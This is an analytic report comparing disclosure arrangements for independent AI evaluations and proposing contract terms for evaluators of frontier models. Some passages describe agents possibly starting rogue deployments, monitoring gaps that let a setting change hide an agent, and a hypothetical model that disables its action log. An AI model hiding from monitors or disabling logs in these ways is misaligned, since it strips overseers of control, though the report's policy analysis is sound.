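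When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can update the model for everyone at once, so users don't need 30 days to install an update. If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A 90-day wait can also be too long when evaluators test a model before release. OpenAI gave METR its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the launch. If METR had reported a serious flaw that day and then waited 90 days to publish it, the public would have used the model for about two months before learning of the flaw. A delay protects existing users of software already on sale while the maker works on a fix, but an unreleased model has no public users to protect, and the company can postpone the launch if it needs more time. The deadline for publishing these findings would therefore have to fall no later than the release.

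Even for a released model, 90 days can be too long. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 came out 69 days after Mythos 5.1. If an evaluator had reported a flaw in Mythos 5.1 on the day it was released, the 90-day deadline would have passed 21 days after Mythos 5.2 came out. Readers would still need to know whether Mythos 5.2 had the same flaw.

The greatest difference is that people who find software flaws usually don't need the maker's permission, which is why makers take their deadlines seriously. An evaluator with pre-deployment access has signed a contract and wants to be invited back, so it can't credibly threaten to publish after 90 days unless the company agreed to this before the tests began.

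An early notice like Project Zero's would be easier to agree on than full publication, since it reveals only that an evaluator has reported something. It might still cause alarm. Willis hopes that people now accept flaws as normal in any complex software, but newspapers would probably run a story about a new AI model on the basis of the notice alone.

### Legal protection and flaw reports for AI researchers

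Researchers who test public AI models without an invitation are closer to traditional flaw finders, but they usually need an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what he called its plagiarism, and replacing his accounts cost him hundreds of dollars.

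Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independently reviewed appeals process could restore accounts after a mistaken suspension. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges.

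Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven companies and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered researchers partial legal protection, while the other three offered none. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from someone whose results it disliked. Longpre and colleagues also collected accounts of people choosing safer topics or sharing results only with close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations with researchers who had gone ahead despite the risks, so they leave out anyone the risks had stopped.

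OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, presented a broader plan. The plan includes a standard report form that records the system tested, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the paper also recommends stating how often the bad output appears, which would help determine whether a later version has improved.

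They also want a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. Models often share flaws, but a researcher may report a flaw to only one developer. The centre would pass the report to every company affected and set a delay before publication. Choosing that delay would be difficult, because one company might fix the flaw months before another. Project Zero faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws, and extended its deadline to 216 days.

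So far, companies have mostly adopted practices that each can run by itself. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). A problem has to be in an active OpenAI product, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, so the programme does not help anyone learn about unreleased models. In July, OpenAI turned a separate bounty on its biological safeguards into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

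In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies can adopt it instead of writing their own, but it is voluntary, like the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It would reduce the legal risk of uninvited testing, but it wouldn't give evaluators access to models before release.

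### How OpenAI reports flaws in other companies' software

OpenAI also finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix.

More reports do mean more work for makers, especially volunteers who maintain free software. But Google tried open-ended timelines for over a decade and abandoned them because repairs were too slow. AI may also shorten the time that makers can safely take, perhaps to less than 90 days. Another commenter on Schneier's blog noted that AI systems are good at working out the original flaw from a patch, and that similar flaws probably exist elsewhere in the code.

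OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows the company to publish a software flaw without the maker's consent when attackers are using the flaw, when the maker can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or when publication is essential to protect the public interest. Software makers therefore have some reason to respond, although they can't know how long OpenAI will wait.

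The contract excerpts that OpenAI published the same year gave its evaluators no comparable right, even if the company failed to act on a serious finding about an unreleased model.

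## Ways of publishing an evaluation: review, redaction, embargo and default disclosure

Evaluators of unreleased models have to secure their right to publish before testing starts. Medical researchers and prison inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. University doctors generally let a drug company read their papers before publication but don't let it block them. Europe's anti-torture inspectors keep each report secret until the government they inspected agrees to release it.

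### Drug trials: the right to read but not to veto

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, later part of Boots, hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three cheaper versions. By the end of 1990 she had found that patients could use all four interchangeably. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include a similar restriction on evaluators.

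Besides refusing consent, Boots spent four years listing supposed faults in the study, according to *Thyroid Storm* (1997) by Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). University investigators found only minor faults that were easy to correct. In January 1995, less than two weeks before JAMA was due to print the paper, Boots threatened legal action and Dong withdrew it. Boots staff had meanwhile used her data to publish an analysis with the opposite conclusion. JAMA printed Dong's paper in April 1997, a year after The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year.

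Most universities now refuse contracts like Dong's. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), by Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert, reports a survey of the officials who negotiate trial contracts at American medical schools. Of the 107 schools that took part, more than 85% would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. Universities still commonly let sponsors review a paper for 30 to 60 days before publication, sometimes with extra time for a patent application.

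The schools were less strict about other ways of influencing a paper.

| What the sponsor wants to do | Schools that would allow it | Schools that would not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Add its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Stop researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A sponsor can therefore shape what readers see even where vetoes are banned. The survey recorded the schools' policies, not how often sponsors got what they wanted.

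Medical journals helped enforce the ban. In 2001 the editors of leading journals announced that they would not consider studies whose sponsors could withhold publication. A drug company wants its trials in those journals because doctors read them, so it has a reason to accept the terms. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, and no comparable publisher can reject a report because the company had a veto.

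Sponsors could also hire other researchers. Thomas Bodenheimer reported in *Uneasy Alliance* (2000) that academic centres' share of the drug industry's spending on trials fell from 80% in 1991 to 40% in 1998, as commercial research firms took over the work. Sponsors moved mainly because those firms were faster and cheaper, but the firms were also less interested in publishing. An AI company that disliked METR's terms could similarly hire a consultancy.

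Since 2007, American law has also required sponsors to post the results of many clinical trials on a public register, usually within a year of the trial ending. This default disclosure has worked only partly. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine late sponsors but had not fined any. A publication date in an AI contract could fail in the same way if the company controls the release of the report and faces no penalty for missing the date.

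### The anti-torture committee's public statements

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee visits prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where states detain people. It works under the 1987 European Convention for the Prevention of Torture. Under Article 8, the committee's inspectors have unlimited access to these places and can interview detainees in private. Article 9 allows a state to object to a particular visit only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious disorder.

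Under Article 10, the committee sends the state a report with recommendations after each visit. Article 11 keeps the report confidential until the state asks the committee to publish it, which most states eventually do. Some have agreed to publication in advance. Under its rules, the committee may publish the whole report if a state releases only part of it or comments publicly on its contents, which discourages selective quotation.

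If a state fails to cooperate or refuses to improve conditions, Article 10 lets the committee make a public statement. The state must first have a chance to give its views, and two-thirds of the committee's members must agree. By the end of 2024 the committee had made several hundred visits and issued eleven public statements about six states.

| State | Years of statements | What followed |
|---|---|---|
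| Turkey | 1992, 1996 | A 1997 law shortened police custody, and Turkey later let the committee publish its reports |
| Russia | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019 | Russia kept most reports secret and in 2025 passed a law to leave the treaty |
| Greece | 2011 | Later visits still found very poor prison conditions |
| Bulgaria | 2015, 2021 | Bulgaria reformed its prison law in 2017; the second statement was about psychiatric hospitals and care homes |
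| Belgium | 2017 | A 2019 law guaranteed minimum staffing during prison strikes |
| Azerbaijan | 2024 | Unclear |

Belgium is probably the best example of success, because the committee had asked for minimum staffing for more than a decade and got it within two years of going public. The other improvements had additional causes. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, and Bulgaria was losing cases over its prisons at the European Court of Human Rights.

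The statements did not quickly end the committee's access. It visited Chechnya again after each of its first three statements about torture there. Russia left the treaty six years after the fourth, and blamed a dispute over its seat on the committee. The treaty helps explain why access continued, because a government that wants to keep inspectors out has to break or leave it, whereas an AI company can just decline to renew a contract.

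Secrecy gives a government time to fix problems without public embarrassment, but it can also leave detainees and voters uninformed for years. A government can prolong the secrecy by making small concessions whenever the committee seems likely to issue a public statement. INPO's confidential ratings of nuclear plants allow similar delays, but a regulator can close a plant, whereas the committee's strongest sanction is publicity.

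### METR's joint report on four companies

In the first half of 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring.

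METR first wrote a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in a joint public report, as METR explained when it released the results in May. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report itself.

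METR concluded that agents at the four named companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This conclusion is alarming, but a customer can't tell from it which company has the worst problem.

A pooled finding can make a company with a serious fault look safer than it did before the test. Suppose readers give each of the four companies a 40% chance of having such a fault, and METR then reports that exactly one of them has it. Without other clues, readers would now give each company a 25% chance, including the one with the fault. Separate reports would have made the other three look safer still, because readers would have known that they had no such fault.

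Pooling also changes which companies want to take part. In the payoff model from the first section, a company loses 10 from an adverse finding. If all four companies share that loss equally, each loses 2.5 for every company with a fault. The middle column below gives the loss a company expects if each of the other three has a 40% chance of a fault.

| Company's own chance of a fault | Expected loss in a joint report | Expected loss in a separate report |
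|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 6 |

A joint report therefore appeals to companies that expect to do worse than their rivals, but not to those that expect to do better. It also weakens the incentive to improve, because a company that fixes a fault reduces its own loss by only 2.5 instead of 10. A safe company could protect itself by publishing its private report, if its agreement with METR allowed it. Companies that didn't publish theirs would then look worse, as in the unravelling argument.

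METR's report was not fully pooled, because it included findings from a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which Anthropic let a METR employee carry out in March. In one case the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent from them. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day of hearing about it. By giving METR deeper access than its rivals did, Anthropic exposed itself to more criticism by name.

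OpenAI allowed a similar test anyway. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, which METR made public on 22 October 2026. OpenAI may have agreed because it badly needed to show that its monitoring worked after the Hugging Face attack.

Another limitation of the joint report was that METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Readers could not tell which conclusions rested on evidence they had not seen.

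### Checking another author's redactions

METR has also checked what Anthropic removed from its own risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that it planned to keep from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the cuts by four tests, which METR had first used on an earlier Anthropic report in 2025:

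- how much Anthropic removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth cut for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm while adding little to what the public knew about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

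This kind of check helps readers judge a company's reasons for its redactions, but it covers only material the company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also told METR things privately that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. A company could therefore avoid questions about its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the first draft.

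That limitation mattered in METR's next review, which covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The argument contained no redactions but relied heavily on unpublished evidence, chiefly a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support the conclusion. On the key question, whether the model might replace a junior researcher within three months, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months in public use.

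Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's reviews but blocked neither, though the second was quite damaging. METR reworded one minor point in the first to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and changed nothing in the second. It published each review in two versions, one on Anthropic's original text and one on the text with Anthropic's actual or expected revisions. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's revisions to the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones. If METR had published only the final version, readers could not have seen those improvements or any softening of the review.

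### A veto that the public can see

Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout both reviews, that they were taking place, so a veto on publishing the findings would have been obvious. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a similar "exit clause", under which a company can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the evaluation.

The payoff model can help explain why a company might accept such a clause. Suppose the company blocks every adverse report and releases every clean one. Readers can then work out that a blocked report was adverse, but they have no details and journalists have nothing to quote. If this lowers the company's payoff by 4 instead of 10, its expected payoff is 2 − (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 3) = 2.2, compared with −0.2 when the evaluator publishes everything. Clean reports keep their full value because readers know that the evaluator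 found no fault.

A visible veto is therefore much better for the public than a secret one, although nobody outside the company learns what the fault is. This benefit depends on readers being suspicious when a report doesn't appear, and the guessers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were not suspicious enough. A company could also make blocked reports harder to interpret by occasionally blocking one that found no fault and citing confidentiality.

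Evaluators' confidentiality practices can make it harder for outsiders to find out when a company has refused them access. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames. Its policy warns staff that even confirming that they don't have access to something can reveal information. This is sensible, because if METR denied having access to some models, its refusal to comment on another would reveal that it had access to that one. For an evaluator to disclose that a company refused access, a contract has to permit it explicitly, as the 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators do.

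Showing a company a draft can lead to more access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI agreed to two further visits, for a total of six days, so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations described in earlier drafts. When a draft says that evaluators could not check something, the company can either accept that statement or let them check.

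### Standards that evaluators have proposed

In December 2025 several evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in its invitation to the San Diego launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. If enough evaluators refuse to work below the minimum, a company gains less by looking for a lenient one.

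The forum has since added that evaluators who work inside companies should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the company or payments that depend on the result. These conditions protect an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence behind them.

Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations on 30 September 2026. They are based on public reports that test specific claims, like the four in its OpenAI pilot. Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes it harder for a company to change the subject after a bad result, but a report may then omit a danger nobody thought to make a claim about. Apollo's separate conflict-of-interest rules bar staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

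*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the most detailed proposal. Evaluators would publish a full report at least every three months, with their evidence and any recommendations that the company has not yet acted on. The company would reply publicly, saying which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out. Regular reports would make it harder to withhold an embarrassing one unnoticed, because readers would see that a quarter had been missed. Producing them would also require a lot of work from a small field.

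The proposal would let companies redact sensitive information but not remove findings for being unfavourable. Amodei had suggested allowing redaction of information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to someone else. "Commercially sensitive" is the weakest of these categories, because a company could interpret it too broadly, just as it could "confidential" in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

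Some information should stay out of reports even if the company is willing to publish it. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could help someone repeat the work. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that publishing more of a biological evaluation builds trust and helps other researchers replicate it, but also carries risks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, favours as much transparency as possible by default, so whoever wants to withhold something has to justify it.

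### What the EU's code of practice requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept one duty towards outside evaluators before a model's release and another after it.

Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risks before releasing them. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and openly for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators must know the subject, have good information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

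The company sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, which should include any available reports from outside evaluators. A regulator can therefore see an adverse finding even if the public never does. The code doesn't give evaluators a general right to publish, but it expects the company to let them keep control over publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality.

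After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to sue these evaluators for good-faith testing or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing sooner would be exceptionally dangerous. This limit resembles the deadlines Project Zero uses.

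The definition of a qualified, independent evaluator was still unsettled in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on it. A loose definition would let companies pick friendly evaluators, but under a strict one so few evaluators would qualify that companies could truthfully say they had found none.

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require any company to use those evaluators, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. That paper also argues that a finding should apply only to the version and uses that the evaluator examined, which would stop a company from using an old report to advertise a new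 model.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it protects | What it hides | How a company or state can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited review without a veto (drug trials) | Accuracy and patents | Little, once the paper appears | Draft the paper itself, or keep the data from other researchers |
| Secrecy until consent (anti-torture committee) | The state's chance to improve without embarrassment | Current conditions, sometimes for years | Make small concessions to avoid a public statement |
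| Joint report (METR, 2026) | Each company from being singled out | Which company has which fault | Rely on safer rivals to dilute a bad result |
| Outside check on redactions (METR and Anthropic) | Trade secrets | The redacted details | Leave sensitive facts out of the first draft |
| Visible veto | The details of a fault | Everything except that an evaluation took place | Block some clean reports so that silence means less |
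| Fixed deadline (the 90-day rule for software) | Users, while the maker works on a repair | The fault, until the deadline | Release a new model before the deadline |

None of these designs would be enough on its own for a test before release. A time limit, for instance, prevents endless delay but not broad redactions. The terms below combine several designs as an illustration, and their time limits are guesses at what both sides could manage.

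1. **Announcement.** Before testing begins, the evaluator gives its list of planned tests to a referee chosen by both sides. It may say publicly that it is testing one of the company's models.
2. **Notice.** The evaluator tells the company's head of safety about a serious finding within one working day of confirming it.
3. **Errors.** The company has seven days to point out factual mistakes. The evaluator decides what to change and publishes a list of the changes.
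4. **Redactions.** By day 10 the company may ask the evaluator to remove instructions that would help someone do harm, security weaknesses that it has not yet repaired, specific trade secrets, and personal data or other people's confidential information. It may not remove the conclusion, how often the fault occurred, which version the evaluator tested or what access the company refused. The report marks each cut with its category.
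5. **Disputes.** The referee rules on a disputed cut within five days. Until then the passage stays out, but this does not delay the rest of the report.
6. **Urgent danger.** If people could come to serious harm before the report appears, the evaluator may send the full finding to a named government body at the same time as it tells the company.
7. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes 30 days after notice or on the day of the model's release, whichever comes first. It doesn't need the company's approval, and the company may add a reply. If the company keeps the model out of all use while repairing the fault, the deadline moves to day 90 and the report also covers the repair.
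8. **Selective quotation.** If the company quotes or summarises the findings in public, the evaluator may publish its report at once, with any agreed redactions.

The redaction list leaves out legally privileged material, which Amodei's list included. The interviews about data breaches in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* suggest that a company could otherwise send every awkward document through its lawyers so that it could be redacted. The last term borrows from the anti-torture committee's rules, and would have let an evaluator respond if a company's system card gave a flattering summary of the evaluator's results.

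### An adverse finding, day by day

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, and an evaluator finds that the model sometimes switches off the log of its actions.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator confirms that the log went off in 18 of 120 runs and tells the company's head of safety |
| 5 | The company shows that a bug in the test software, not the model, stopped the log in six of those runs; the evaluator drops them, which leaves 12 of 114, or about 11% |
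| 10 | The company asks for three cuts: the exact prompt that sets off the behaviour, the size of a training run, and a paragraph on how the model found the log |
| 11 | The evaluator accepts the first two and sends the third to the referee, because readers need it to judge whether the model acted deliberately |
| 16 | The referee removes the names of two internal tools from the paragraph and keeps the rest |
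| 21 | The company releases the model, and the evaluator publishes the report with the company's reply |

The review helped the company, because without it the evaluator would have published a rate of 15% that was partly due to the evaluator's own mistake. Under Dong's contract, the company could have used the same six runs to keep arguing for years.

The case becomes harder if the company brings the release forward to day 12, because the report would then come out while the referee was still considering the disputed paragraph. The referee might restore the paragraph four days later, but journalists would already have written their stories. The rule against removing the conclusion or the rate would limit the damage, because the first version would still include the finding that the model switched off its log in about 11% of valid runs.

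The company could instead cancel the release and retrain the model. Publishing on day 30 would then embarrass it for a fault it had caught in time, and might lead other companies to keep evaluators away from early versions. Never publishing would recreate the problem with OpenAI's 2025 terms. The extension to day 90 is a compromise that lets the public learn about the fault and the repair together, as it did with the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The company also has to stop using the model internally, because it could do harm there too.

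Finally, suppose the evaluator had instead found an easy way to get instructions for a biological weapon from the model, which a few hundred customers were already trying. The evaluator would tell the company and the government on day 0. In its public report, it would still disclose that the safeguards had failed and how often, but leave out the method.

### Which terms have been tried

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports roughly followed this process of notice, correction and marked redactions. It is less clear how long the time limits should be. METR published its sabotage review 15 days after sending Anthropic a draft, but published its review of automated research 44 days after its first list of disagreements. A 30-day limit would have forced METR to publish the second review before the two sides had finished correcting it.

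Nobody seems to have tried an outside referee for AI evaluations. OpenAI's own committee hears Transluce's disputes. A good referee would have to understand the technology, keep secrets and have no stake in any AI company, and few people meet all three conditions. If only one or two were available, a company could also cause delays by disputing many cuts at once.

Notifying the government is untested as a term in agreements with private evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would limit such notice to exceptional cases and says it might make companies less willing to take part. The government could probably keep the information confidential, but it might use the information against the company or not act on it, and a referee could do little about either.

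Publication by default has worked for software flaws, where the finder doesn't need the maker's permission, but less well for drug trials. The biggest uncertainties are whether an AI company would agree to it before a model's release, and whether it would invite the evaluator back after the first bad report. A contract can't guarantee another invitation, because the company is free not to sign a new one. The evaluator could at least insist on the right to say that its access had ended and whether the company had given a reason.
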